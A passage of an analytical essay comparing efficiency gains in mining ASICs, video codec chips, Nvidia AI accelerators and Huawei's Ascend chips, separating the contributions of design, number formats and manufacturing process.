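Lower voltage could account for the rest. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a 7% cut would explain the machine's remaining excess, and a 20 to 26% cut would explain the chip's. Cuts of this size are plausible because the forecast assumed a clock of 1,400 MHz and a chip in a low-voltage mode has to run more slowly, but none of these makers gives its voltages. Running more slowly takes more silicon per unit of hashing speed. Part of the improvement in energy therefore requires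 spending more on chips, which will be worthwhile only while silicon is cheap relative to electricity.

Gains in mining efficiency have clearly slowed. The first mining ASIC, Canaan's Avalon of 2013, used 6,000 J/TH, or about 0.17 billion hashes per joule. Over the next five or so years, efficiency rose about a hundredfold to the best figure in the 2019 study. In the seven or eight years since, it has risen another sixfold when measured on whole machines, or eight- to tenfold when measured on a bare chip in its most efficient mode.

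Mining chips have used mostly the same blueprint since 2014, and Fidelity attributes the largest gains since then to the foundry, the company that manufactures the chips. Bitdeer has made the only serious attempt to get a large gain from circuit design. An ordinary CMOS circuit takes charge from the power supply to switch a wire on and discards it when the wire switches off. Bitdeer's designers planned to use the same charge four to six times. Four uses would cut the energy by 75% and five by 80%, which matches the improvement the company announced. It promised 5 J/TH from chips made on a process a couple of generations old.

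A four- or fivefold gain at a fixed node would be larger than everything else designers have achieved since the first mining ASICs, but so far it hasn't arrived. Bitdeer split SEAL04 into two designs. The first samples of one used less than 10 J/TH but, as Bitdeer (2025) acknowledged, more than the 5 J/TH target. The new architecture appears to be in the other design, which the company called "significantly delayed" in November 2025. Two months later, Bitdeer (2026) reported only that development was continuing. If the chip works, it will be good evidence that designers can miss a large gain for more than a decade, even when the computation is completely fixed.

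### Video decoders

A codec compresses video for storage and transmission and decompresses it for viewing. A standard such as H.264, released in 2003, specifies exactly how a decoder must turn the compressed bits back into pictures, so decoding is almost as fixed a task as mining until a new standard comes out.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared 12 decoder chips from research papers published between 2006 and 2017. The fastest decodes 64 times as many pixels per second as the 2006 chip, and the most efficient decodes 34 times as many per joule. Over that period, the manufacturing process moved from 180 nm to 40 and 28 nm, and one of the 2017 designs had about 36 times as many transistors as the 2006 chip. CSR was below one for the best chips, so they improved less than their transistors should have allowed. The two researchers explain on Computer Architecture Today that engineers had studied video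 decoding for three decades and that recent designs use similar building blocks.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the later designs, because it counts every pixel as the same amount of work. The 2006 chip decodes H.264 for high-definition television. A 2007 chip handles several standards, and a 2010 chip also handles 3D video, which it must assemble from more than one view. These extra abilities take up transistors without adding to the pixel count, so some of the decline in CSR probably comes from the change in task rather than worse design.

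The projections for video decoders at 5 nm covered a much wider range than those for mining, with further improvements of 3 to 130 times in speed and 1.2 to 14 times in energy efficiency. The decoders in this sample measure only 1.7 to 16 mm², and the projection allowed them 7 watts, ten times the most any of them had used. Most of the projected speed would come from using more transistors and more power. The study's chart also puts the two energy projections only 3.4 times apart, which doesn't match the range in its text, so these figures deserve less weight than the ones for mining.

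### Turning a processor into a video encoder

Encoding leaves more room for design than decoding. The standard fixes what a decoder must accept, but an encoder can use any method to find a compact description of each frame, and a longer search usually finds a better one. Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues studied encoding in *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (2011) to find the source of the large first gain from specialization. They started with a chip of four simple processors that encoded high-definition H.264 video, and customized it step by step. The unmodified chip used 500 times as much energy as an ASIC doing the same job.

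Each instruction on the original processors took about 140 picojoules, while the operations the task needs, mostly on whole numbers of 8 to 16 bits, take a few tenths of a picojoule. Eliminating the energy used to fetch and decode instructions, the overhead people usually blame, would have improved efficiency by less than a third. The rest of the wasted energy went to reading and writing registers (the processor's small working memory), fetching data, and the control and timing circuits. Keeping only the arithmetic units would have cut energy use by a factor of 20, far short of 500, which suggests the units themselves were more general than the job required.

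The first round of changes added features like those in GPUs and modern CPUs. Single instructions now performed 8 to 18 operations at once, the processors issued two or three instructions per cycle, and some common sequences of operations were each combined into one instruction. Energy use fell by a factor of ten. The chip still used 50 times as much energy as the ASIC, and about 90% of it went to overhead.

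The second round built circuits for each part of the algorithm. The most demanding part is motion search, which takes a block of 16 × 16 pixels and looks for the most similar block in an earlier frame by adding up 256 differences for each candidate position. Hameed and colleagues built a unit that computes all 256 in one cycle. Its own storage can shift the whole picture by one pixel in any direction, so the next comparison reuses nearly all the data already there. About 40% of the energy used in motion search then went into arithmetic. The energy saving for the whole encoder reached a factor of 160, which brought its energy use within three times that of the ASIC.

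The final stage of the encoder, which packs the results into as few bits as possible, was much harder to improve. Its steps run largely in sequence, so performing many operations at once hardly helps, and even custom circuits reduced its energy use only eightfold. This stage used less than 2% of the chip's energy at the start, but more than any other stage once the others had been made efficient.

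All of these gains came from design, not from a better process node, and they show how soon such gains run out. Parallel instructions gave a factor of 10 and custom circuits another factor of 16, which left a factor of 3 between the result and the ASIC.

### Google's transcoding chip

Google faced the encoding problem on a much larger scale. YouTube converts every uploaded video into several resolutions and formats, a process called transcoding. *Warehouse-Scale Video Acceleration* (Ranganathan, Stodolsky and colleagues, 2021) describes the video coding unit (VCU), the chip Google built for this work. Each VCU has ten encoder cores, and a server holds 20 VCUs. The table shows the paper's results for two standards, H.264 and Google's newer VP9. Performance per cost is speed divided by the price of the system plus the cost of running it for three years, relative to a server with two Intel Skylake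 CPUs.

| System | H.264, million pixels/s | VP9, million pixels/s | H.264, performance per cost | VP9, performance per cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU server | 714 | 154 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| With 4 Nvidia T4 GPUs | 2,484 | – | 1.5× | – |
| With 8 VCUs | 5,973 | 6,122 | 4.4× | 20.8× |
| With 20 VCUs | 14,932 | 15,306 | 7.0× | 33.3× |

For H.264, the VCU system does 6.7 times as much work per watt as the CPU server, far below the factor of 500 that Hameed and colleagues started with. But the two comparisons are very different. Skylake CPUs already have parallel instructions, which accounted for a factor of 10 in the earlier study. Google also tuned its software well and measured whole systems instead of single chips.

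The CPUs are almost five times slower on VP9 than on H.264, while the VCUs are equally fast on both. In slides for the chip conference Hot Chips, Google equated one VCU with one two-CPU server on H.264 and with five on VP9. Moving to the more demanding standard raised the cost advantage of custom hardware from 7 times to 33 times. The mining task has no new versions, so designers of mining chips can't increase their advantage this way.

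Google's engineers deliberately put only the stable parts of the job into circuits. Searching for matching blocks and encoding them required the most computation and was stable enough to fix in hardware, and decoding was even more stable. They left rate control, which decides how many bits each frame gets, in ordinary software. At launch, the chip needed 11.5% more bits for H.264 and 18% more for VP9 than the best software encoders to reach the same quality on a public benchmark. Over the following months, the engineers improved the rate control until the chip needed fewer bits than the software, without changing its transistors or circuits.

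### How new standards move the task

VP9 belongs to a series of video standards that use more computation to save bits. HEVC officially succeeded H.264 in 2013, and AV1 succeeded VP9 in 2018. AV2 is meant to replace AV1. Each new standard gives the encoder more ways to describe part of a picture. The largest block that an encoder can treat as a unit grew from 16 × 16 pixels in H.264 to 64 × 64 in HEVC and VP9, 128 × 128 in AV1 and 256 × 256 in AV2. The newer standards also add methods for predicting a block from its neighbors or from other frames. Large blocks work well for plain areas such as a clear sky, but detailed areas such as a face need smaller ones. A good encoder has to try many combinations of block size and prediction method to find the one that needs the fewest bits.

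In software, VP9 encoding takes six to eight times as much computation as H.264, according to Ranganathan and colleagues. The VCU's VP9 files were 30% smaller than those of a good H.264 software encoder at the same quality. The best VP9 software compressed video more than the chip did, which implies files about 40% smaller than H.264's. The extra computation is worthwhile for a popular video, because Google encodes it once and sends it out millions of times. Before the VCU, Google used VP9 only for its most popular videos, and some time after upload. Encoding a five-second 4K clip could take 15 minutes on several CPU cores. With the VCU, Google could produce VP9 immediately for new uploads and with a five-second delay for live broadcasts.

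Much of the efficiency gain therefore went into more complex processing of each pixel, which a count of pixels per joule doesn't measure. A decoder chip that processes the same number of pixels as its predecessor may still be a large improvement if it decodes a better standard.

Many televisions and phones have decoders with fixed circuits that cannot play newer video formats, so video services have to keep encoding in the old ones too. The VCU's encoder cores handle only H.264 and VP9, so encoding AV1 in hardware requires a new chip.

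### Where AI resembles each case

Multiplying matrices in a given number format is a fixed, highly parallel task like hashing, so the mining record is a reasonable guide to it. That record suggests that moving off the CPU brings one very large gain and a few small ones afterwards, and that further progress then depends on better transistors. But mining chips benefit unusually well from better transistors because they need hardly any memory. AI chips contain a lot of memory, and on-chip memory has been shrinking more slowly than logic. Their reliance on memory also means that custom arithmetic circuits may help AI less than they helped mining. Hameed and colleagues point out that when memory dominates the energy use of a task, an ASIC is not much better than a processor.

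AI resembles video in that its task keeps changing, but it changes faster and with fewer restrictions. A new video standard arrives every five to ten years and is useful only once millions of devices can decode it. An AI company can change its model or number format whenever its own chips support the new version. New video standards have also made the work on each pixel harder, whereas a shorter number format makes each multiplication in AI easier. Miners and video decoders cannot reduce precision in this way, because a miner must get every bit of a hash right and a decoder must follow its standard exactly. Their histories are therefore of little use for estimating how much AI can gain from less precise arithmetic.

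Hameed and colleagues anticipated this route in 2011. Floating-point operations use about ten times as much energy as the small integer operations in their encoder, so a processor's overhead is a smaller share of the total energy in floating-point programs, and customizing the chip saves less. They argued that to reach the efficiency of an ASIC, programmers would have to rework their algorithms to use simple, low-energy operations and fetch less from memory.

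## What made AI chips faster since 2012

AI developers have largely followed that advice, and shorter numbers are the largest factor in the best-known account of why AI chips got faster. That account comes from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist and a co-author of *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*. His *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) put the gain in peak throughput per chip at 1,000 times in ten years and split it into four factors. His *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extended the period to twelve years and the gain to about 5,000 times, and added die area as a fifth factor.

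| Factor | 2012 to 2022 (K20X to H100) | 2012 to 2024 (K20X to B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Structured sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Die area | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Complex instructions, such as the V100's matrix instruction, spread the energy of one fetch and decode over many operations. Total die area also grew because the B200 uses two dies as one GPU, each about as large as the manufacturing equipment can print. In his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture at the National University of Singapore, Dally (2026) admitted that "we kind of cheated a little bit" by using two dies.

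The products match the chips' specifications closely. Dally's chart runs as follows.

| Chip | Year | Operation counted | Trillion per second | Gain on the previous chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 32-bit | 3.94 | – |
| M40 | 2015 | 32-bit | 6.84 | 1.7× |
| P100 | 2016 | 16-bit | 21.2 | 3.1× |
| V100 | 2017 | 16-bit, matrix instructions | 125 | 5.9× |
| Quadro RTX 8000 | 2018 | 8-bit, matrix instructions | 261 | 2.1× |
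| A100 | 2020 | 8-bit, with sparsity | 1,248 | 4.8× |
| H100 | 2022 | 8-bit, with sparsity | 4,000 | 3.2× |
| B200 | 2024 | 4-bit, with sparsity | 20,000 | 5.0× |

The total is solid as long as one accepts a 4-bit operation with half its weights at zero as equivalent to a 32-bit one, but the individual factors are much rougher. The factor of 12.5 is exactly 1,000 divided by the other three, so it may be a residual, like the chip specialization return (CSR). The format factor of 32 doesn't match Dally's explanation in the lecture that a multiplier's energy falls about fourfold each time the number's length is halved. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which would give a factor of 64.

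Energy efficiency improved 1,250 times according to Dally, a quarter as much as speed. The difference comes from power use, which rose about fourfold, from 235 watts for the K20X to around 1,000 for the B200. By Dally's figures, doubling the die area accounts for a factor of two. The other factor of two came from using more power per square millimeter. The breakdown doesn't include that increase, so some of its factors must be too high if they are meant to measure efficiency.

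### The same history at a fixed number format

The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 180 AI accelerators and fits a separate trend for each number format. It finds that 16-bit performance has grown 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, and that 32-bit performance shows a similar trend. Twelve years of 36% growth would multiply performance by 40, compared with Dally's figure of 5,000.

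The 16-bit trend is harder to interpret than the 32-bit one because its data mix two kinds of circuit. The H100's figure, 130 trillion operations per second, is the rate of its ordinary arithmetic units, but the B200's figure, 2,200 trillion, is the rate of its tensor cores (Nvidia's name for the units that carry out matrix instructions). For 32-bit performance, an earlier Epoch AI report, from 2023, found the same 2.3-year doubling over nearly two decades, close to the pace of Moore's law.

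In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that tensor cores are on average about 6 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic when they use TF32 (a 19-bit format), 11 times as fast with 16-bit numbers and 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. These gains make up about half of the overall improvement since the formats appeared. Epoch AI also gives a figure of 59 times for the H100 at 8 bits, but its table implies 30. The higher figure matches the H100's rate with sparsity.

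Another way to break down the speedup from the K20X to the B200 is to change one factor at a time, using Epoch AI's entries and Dally's B200 figure.

| Chip and operation | Trillion per second | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| K20X, 32-bit, ordinary units | 3.94 | – |
| B200, 32-bit, ordinary units | 62 | 16× |
| B200, TF32, tensor cores | 1,100 | 18× |
| B200, 16-bit, tensor cores | 2,200 | 2× |
| B200, 8-bit, tensor cores | 4,500 | 2× |
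| B200, 4-bit, tensor cores | 10,000 | 2.2× |
| B200, 4-bit, with sparsity | 20,000 | 2× |

(The 2.2 should probably be 2, since published B200 rates vary by about 10% between versions of the chip.)

Here the formats shorter than TF32 contribute a factor of about 9, compared with Dally's factor of 32 for the full reduction from 32 bits. Some of the difference arises because the tensor-core step already includes the shortening from 32 bits to 19. Most of it arises because the two methods measure different things. Halving the length of a number may cut the energy of a multiplication to a quarter, but it only doubles the chip's peak rate, probably because the wires and registers feeding the multipliers carry a fixed number of bits per second and so can deliver only twice as many numbers.

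The first step matters most for the accelerator wall. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic got 16 times faster without short formats, matrix instructions or sparsity. Dally's factors for process and die area multiply to only 6, and the remaining factor of 2.6 is counted under formats and instructions instead.

A third method, which Epoch AI uses in its study of prices, multiplies each chip's peak rate by the number of bits in the format, so that one 16-bit operation counts as much as four 4-bit ones. By this measure, the GB300, an improved Blackwell chip from 2025, has about 200 times the performance of the P100 at 5.5 times the price. The same method reduces the gain between Dally's two endpoints from 5,000 to about 320 when sparsity is excluded. Most of that remaining gain is due to transistors and tensor cores.

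### Who gets credit for the extra transistors

Dally's factor of 3 for the manufacturing process looks very small next to the growth in transistor counts. The K20X has 7.1 billion transistors, the H100 has 80 billion, and the B200 has 208 billion, 29 times as many as the K20X.

In the Singapore lecture, Dally gauges the manufacturing process's contribution by its gain in performance per watt. Between the 28 nm and 4 nm nodes, the spacing of the metal wires, which he considers the measure that matters, shrank by slightly less than a factor of 3. The node names suggest a factor of 7, but Dally calls them "a little bit made up."

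That figure is a length, but the number of transistors that fit on a chip depends on area. If the spacing shrinks almost threefold in both directions, almost nine times as many transistors fit into a square millimeter. The B200 also has nearly three times the silicon area of the K20X (about 1,600 mm² against 560), and together these give roughly the 29-fold increase. Dally's 3 and the count of 29 are compatible because they measure different things.

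The table below divides the same total gain in three ways. "Transistors" includes die area in every row except Dally's H100 row.

| Method | H100: transistors | H100: design | B200: transistors | B200: design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dally's factors | 2.5× | 400× | 6× | 800× |
| Transistor count | 11× | 90× | 29× | 173× |
| Transistor count × clock speed | 28× | 36× | 73× | 69× |

Because the factors multiply, it makes sense to compare their shares on a logarithmic scale. Transistors account for 21% of the B200's gain by Dally's method, 40% by count, and 50% if the clock, which is about 2.5 times as fast, is also attributed to them. The 50% figure is too high because it ignores the power limit. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's method, which caps the number of active transistors, would give a lower share.

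The answer depends so much on the method because taking away either the newer design or the extra transistors removes most of the gain. Suppose engineers in 2012 had the B200's design but only the K20X's 7.1 billion transistors. They could have built one twenty-ninth of a B200, with a peak of about 690 trillion operations per second instead of 20,000 trillion, even at the modern clock speed, which a 28 nm chip would have struggled to reach. If engineers in 2024 had 208 billion transistors but only the K20X's design, they could have built 29 copies of the K20X, which would perform 115 trillion operations per second at its original clock speed.

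The second chip also supports Dally's way of counting. Twenty-nine copies of the K20X would draw about 6,900 watts on the old process. Dividing that by Dally's factor of 3 gives 2,300 watts, more than twice what a B200 uses. Without designs that use less energy per operation, most of the extra transistors would have had to sit idle.

The first chip is more relevant for forecasting what happens when transistor budgets stop growing. Nearly all of a B200's matrix units are built from transistors that a 2012 chip did not have. Dally's breakdown is a good guide to where the energy savings came from, but it does not show that chips could have improved 800-fold with the transistors of 2012.

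### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin at equal precision

The same problem recurs with each generation, because chipmakers usually advertise the rate in the shortest number format a chip supports. Nvidia's specifications for its last three generations are below, in quadrillions of operations per second without sparsity. The power figures for Rubin are reported limits for two configurations.

| | H100 (Hopper, 2022) | B200 (Blackwell, 2024) | Rubin (2026) |
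|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 8-bit | 2.0 | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit | – | 10 | 35 (training), 50 (inference) |
| Transistors, billions | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| Power, watts | 700 | 1,000 | 1,800–2,300 |

On Dally's chart, the B200 is five times as fast as the H100, but users get the full gain only if they switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. At 8 bits, the B200 is 2.25 times as fast, or 58% faster per watt. Because the B200 has two dies and the H100 has one, each die is only about 12% faster.

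The B200 does less 8-bit computation per transistor than its predecessor, because it has 2.6 times as many transistors but is only 2.25 times as fast. A simple version of CSR, using only transistor counts, would be 0.87. If the 4-bit rate counts in full, CSR is about 1.9, but whether it should count in full depends on how well models work with 4-bit numbers.

Rubin has no shorter number format than Blackwell, so the advertised step from 10 to 50 compares speeds at equal precision, at least nominally. But 16-bit speed rises only 1.8-fold, about as much as power does, so 16-bit operations per watt stay flat or fall by up to a fifth. At 4 bits, operations per watt rise by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 with the training rate and 2.2 to 2.8 with the inference rate. Nvidia's engineers evidently devoted most of the new transistors and power to the short formats.

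They had already begun to do this with Blackwell Ultra, the revision of Blackwell used in the B300 and GB300. It has 1.5 times Blackwell's 4-bit performance, according to IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026). In Epoch AI's table, its 8-bit integer rate fell to 160 trillion operations per second, from 4,500 trillion on the B200, though it still handles 8-bit floating-point numbers at full speed. Designers can make space for a format that more customers want by removing one that few need, but only while there are formats left to remove.

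From Hopper to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose fourfold in four years, or about 41% a year, close to Epoch AI's long-run trend. Speed per watt rose by only 20 to 55% over the four years. Models that need 16 bits throughout now train and run faster mainly because each GPU contains more silicon and uses more power.

### From peak to delivered performance

All of these figures are peak rates. In a 2023 report, Epoch AI estimated that training achieves 20 to 70% of the peak. Software can change that share greatly on the same chip. Dally recalls that six months of tuning made the H100 2.5 to 3 times as fast on the industry benchmark MLPerf. A comparison can therefore understate a new chip's advantage over an old one if it is made soon after launch, and overstate it if the old chip's software is out of date.

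Blackwell Ultra's peak 4-bit speed is 50% higher than Blackwell's, and MLPerf results show fairly directly how much of that gain appears in practice. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a page of benchmark results, covers four AI models on racks of GB200 (Blackwell) and GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) GPUs. Per GPU, the GB300 is 19 to 39% faster. On one model, Qwen3-VL, eight-GPU systems of the two generations are equally fast. Different companies submitted some of the results, so part of the variation comes from their software, but none of these tests showed the full 50% gain.

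Speedups on real workloads can also be far larger than gains in peak performance. Large models run on many GPUs at once, and when they generate text, memory and the links between chips often limit their speed more than arithmetic does. Memory bandwidth had been a growing bottleneck, doubling only about every four years in Epoch AI's 2023 data. Blackwell racks connect 72 GPUs closely enough to share the work on one model, while Hopper servers typically connect eight.

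*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. The index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. Agents are demanding to serve because they keep long histories. In the workload used for the index, each request has 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) already in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process.

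Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* used this index and chip sales to find in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6 times. Both figures cover all AI chips sold to date, so much of the growth came from having more chips. Agent capacity per unit of 8-bit computing power grew about 1.8 times, the ratio of the two figures.

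*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the total capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. Blackwell chips made up half of the raw computing power but 73% of the agent capacity. By the index, one GB300 can do the work of eight H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory), although its peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times as high.

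Some of that eightfold gain may again come from a change of number format. Chips that support low-precision arithmetic also score higher on the index, and the GB300's 4-bit peak is about 7.5 times the H200's 8-bit peak. The index is also an estimate from specifications. When Epoch AI checked it using the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput.

Nvidia's comparisons for the same pair of generations are much higher and vary widely. Nvidia reports that the GB300 does up to 15 times as much agent work per megawatt as the H200 on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much on Kimi K3. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 61,400 simultaneous agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for Hopper, a factor of 24. IT-Online repeats a claim of up to 50 times on a different benchmark.

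Chip design alone can't explain a range from 15 to 80. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, but a Hopper server with eight H200s has only about 1.1 terabytes of memory. The model therefore has to be split across servers, and data has to travel over the slower connections between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, would fit on one server at 4 bits. The factor of 80 is probably real for anyone who has to run Kimi K3 on H200s, but it mostly reflects how poorly that model suits the older system.

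Rubin shows the same contrast between workloads. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin's first MLPerf results showed more than ten times the agent throughput per watt of the previous generation, but at most about twice the training performance. Training keeps the arithmetic units busier, so it depends more on the kind of peak rate that has been growing slowly.

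Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the total stock. The move from Hopper to Blackwell combined a new 4-bit format, more memory and much larger groups of connected GPUs. From the GB300 to Rubin, the index predicts a gain of about 2.2 times per GPU. Since a GB300 uses up to 1,400 watts, that comes to between 1.3 and 1.7 times per watt.

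## AI chips compared with the manufacturing process held back

Nvidia has usually given its AI chips a new process and a new design at the same time, so its history cannot show what either would have achieved alone. Two other cases come closer to isolating the effect of design, because in both the design advances while the process stays old. *Defying Moore*, a modeling study by Michael Davies and Karthikeyan Sankaralingam, compares a simulated 12 nm chip with real 7 and 5 nm chips. The other case is the Chinese company Huawei, which has to use older processes because of US export controls.

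### What newer nodes add

Davies and Sankaralingam split a program's running time into three shares. Memory bandwidth limits the share r_bw, arithmetic limits r_c, and latency limits r_l, which covers operations too small to keep the chip busy. Each share shrinks by its own speedup s:

$$\text{speedup}=\frac{1}{\frac{r_{bw}}{s_{bw}}+\frac{r_c}{s_c}+\frac{r_l}{s_l}}$$

Between 12 and 3 nm, the model fits 6.7 times as many arithmetic units into the same area and runs them 2.165 times as fast, so s_c is 14.5. Extra area helps latency-limited work much less. If its speedup is the square root of 6.7, s_l is about 2.6. The model keeps s_bw at 1 because a 12 nm chip can use the same memory as a 3 nm one. With the shares that the study uses for language models, the result is

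$$\frac{1}{\frac{0.26}{1}+\frac{0.64}{14.5}+\frac{0.10}{2.6}}\approx 2.9$$

Moore's law would suggest a factor of 8 over three node generations. But even if arithmetic and latency-limited work took no time at all, the program would run only 3.8 times as fast, because it would still have to wait for memory. From 7 to 3 nm, the model gives a gain of just 1.45 times. (Dally's process factor of 3 is a gain in performance per watt, so the match is a coincidence.)

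To check the formula, the two researchers compared Nvidia's 12 nm V100 with its 7 nm A100 on six MLPerf programs. For BERT, a language model from 2018, the formula predicted a speedup of 2.3 and they measured 2.1. None of the six predictions was too low. The least accurate prediction was for a recommendation system, at 1.8 against a measured 1.2, probably because the researchers set the latency share to zero even though latency-limited work takes up 65% of that program's running time.

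This check used the real increases in arithmetic and bandwidth, so it supports the formula but not the speedups the forecast puts into it. For the move from 12 to 7 nm, the forecast assumes 3.4 times the arithmetic and no extra bandwidth, but the A100 has about 2.5 times the V100's arithmetic and 1.7 times its bandwidth. The forecast's total of 2.0 is close to BERT's 2.1 only because the two errors roughly cancel. One source of error is the model's 35% rise in clock speed at 7 nm. Nvidia's 7 nm chip runs at a lower clock speed than its 12 nm predecessor, as the analyst Linley Gwennap noted at a conference covered by AIwire (2020). With no clock gain, the forecast's factor from 12 to 3 nm falls from 2.9 to 2.5.

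The shares are also slightly wrong, because the formula should use shares from the older chip, and the 0.64 for arithmetic comes from a hypothetical 3 nm chip twice as fast as the H100. BERT's measured shares on the V100 (0.25, 0.72 and 0.03) give 3.2. The assumption about memory affects the result much more than either of these small corrections.

### Memory and the move to language models

Holding memory bandwidth constant is reasonable for estimating what a designer loses by staying at 12 nm, as long as that designer can buy the newest memory. It is too pessimistic as a forecast of what manufacturing can still do for AI, because memory improves with manufacturing too. If bandwidth rose only as much as it did from the V100 to the A100, the factor of 2.9 would become 4.2. Rubin has 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with 8 for Blackwell.

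The programs are a bigger problem. BERT reads a whole passage at once and uses each weight many times. A chatbot does something similar when it reads a prompt (prefill), but it then writes its answer one token at a time (decoding). In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) modeled decoding with Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on a reference chip based on Blackwell. Even when serving 32 users together, the chip performs only about 42 operations per byte it reads. It could do about 560, so more than 90% of its arithmetic capacity would sit idle.

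If bandwidth limits decoding 90% of the time and arithmetic limits it the other 10%, the formula gives a gain of only 1.1 times from 12 to 3 nm. With the shares reversed, as they might be in prefill, the gain is 6.2 times. The study's figure of 2.9 lies between the results for these two very different jobs. The lower result often deserves more weight, since DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used ten times as many machines for decoding as for prefill. Bandwidth also limits the gain from better arithmetic circuits, just as it does for better transistors. Quadrupling the bandwidth made decoding about three times as fast for each user in the 2025 model.

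### Galileo, a 12 nm design on paper

The second half of *Defying Moore* holds the process at 12 nm and changes the design. The new design, Galileo, is a grid of small cores, each with a unit that performs the same operation on many numbers at once. A small controller beside each core sends data to the cores that will need it, without waiting for a request. One transmission can serve several cores. Galileo needs less memory traffic than a GPU and works well on small batches. Davies and Sankaralingam simulated two versions, G7 to compete with the A100 and G5 to compete with the H100.

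| | G7 | A100 | G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Die area, mm² | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak 16-bit rate, trillion per second | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Power, watts | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Memory stacks | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Inference speed relative to the GPU | 2.5× | 1× | 1.4× | 1× |
| Training speed relative to the GPU | 2.2× | 1× | 1.1× | 1× |

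G7 has almost the same peak as the A100, so its whole advantage comes from keeping the arithmetic units busy. It also does six to seven times as much work per joule in the simulation. G5 shows where this approach starts to fail. A 12 nm chip with the H100's peak would be larger than manufacturing equipment can print, so G5 has to settle for less. It loses to the H100 on BERT training, where Nvidia's chip switches to 8-bit numbers. (The 756 in the table also belongs to a slower version of the H100. Epoch AI uses 989 for the full one.)

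### Huawei's Ascend chips

Nobody has built Galileo, but Huawei sells chips made on older processes. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI expects SMIC, the manufacturer Huawei relies on, to get no further than a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the 3 nm process Nvidia uses for Rubin.

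Huawei's Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, performs 1 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, half the rate of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. At 4 bits it reaches 2 quadrillion, compared with 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300.

Transistor density explains little of the Ascend 950's gap with either the H100 or the B300. The Ascend 950 has two dies of roughly 400 mm² each, giving it about the same total area as the H100. Scaling Epoch AI's figure for 3 nm by the table in *Defying Moore* puts a 5 nm-class process at about 143 million transistors per square millimeter, 1.3 times SMIC's density. That leaves a factor of about 1.6 between the Ascend and the H100 that density doesn't explain. The B300 has twice the silicon area, so its 6.75-fold lead is the product of a factor of 2 for area, 1.3 for density and about 2.7 for everything else.

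Some of that remainder comes from Nvidia's transistors using less energy and its chips getting a lot of power, rather than from design. Still, the remainder is large enough that Huawei could probably gain a good deal from better design without a new node.

### A roadmap with hardly any new transistors

Huawei plans to release new AI chips with little change in the manufacturing process. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 960 will use the same process as the 950, and the 970's process will probably be only 20% denser. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* gives the specifications that Huawei announced in September 2026. Rates are in quadrillions of operations per second, and Nvidia's are included for comparison.

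| Chip | Expected | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | on sale | 4.5 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | 17.5 | 35 (training) | 22 |

Using an earlier roadmap, in which 4-bit speed doubled with each generation, Epoch AI concluded that most of the gain would have to come from packaging, meaning larger dies or more dies per chip. Packaging probably still explains the doubling of 8-bit speed from the 950 to the 960. But the 960PR now also does four 4-bit operations for every 8-bit one, up from two on the 950. Tom's Hardware infers that Huawei has reworked the low-precision circuits. If so, the design doubled 4-bit speed relative to 8-bit speed on an unchanged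 process, and that entire factor of two would count toward the chip specialization return (CSR). The gain helps only models that run well on 4-bit numbers.

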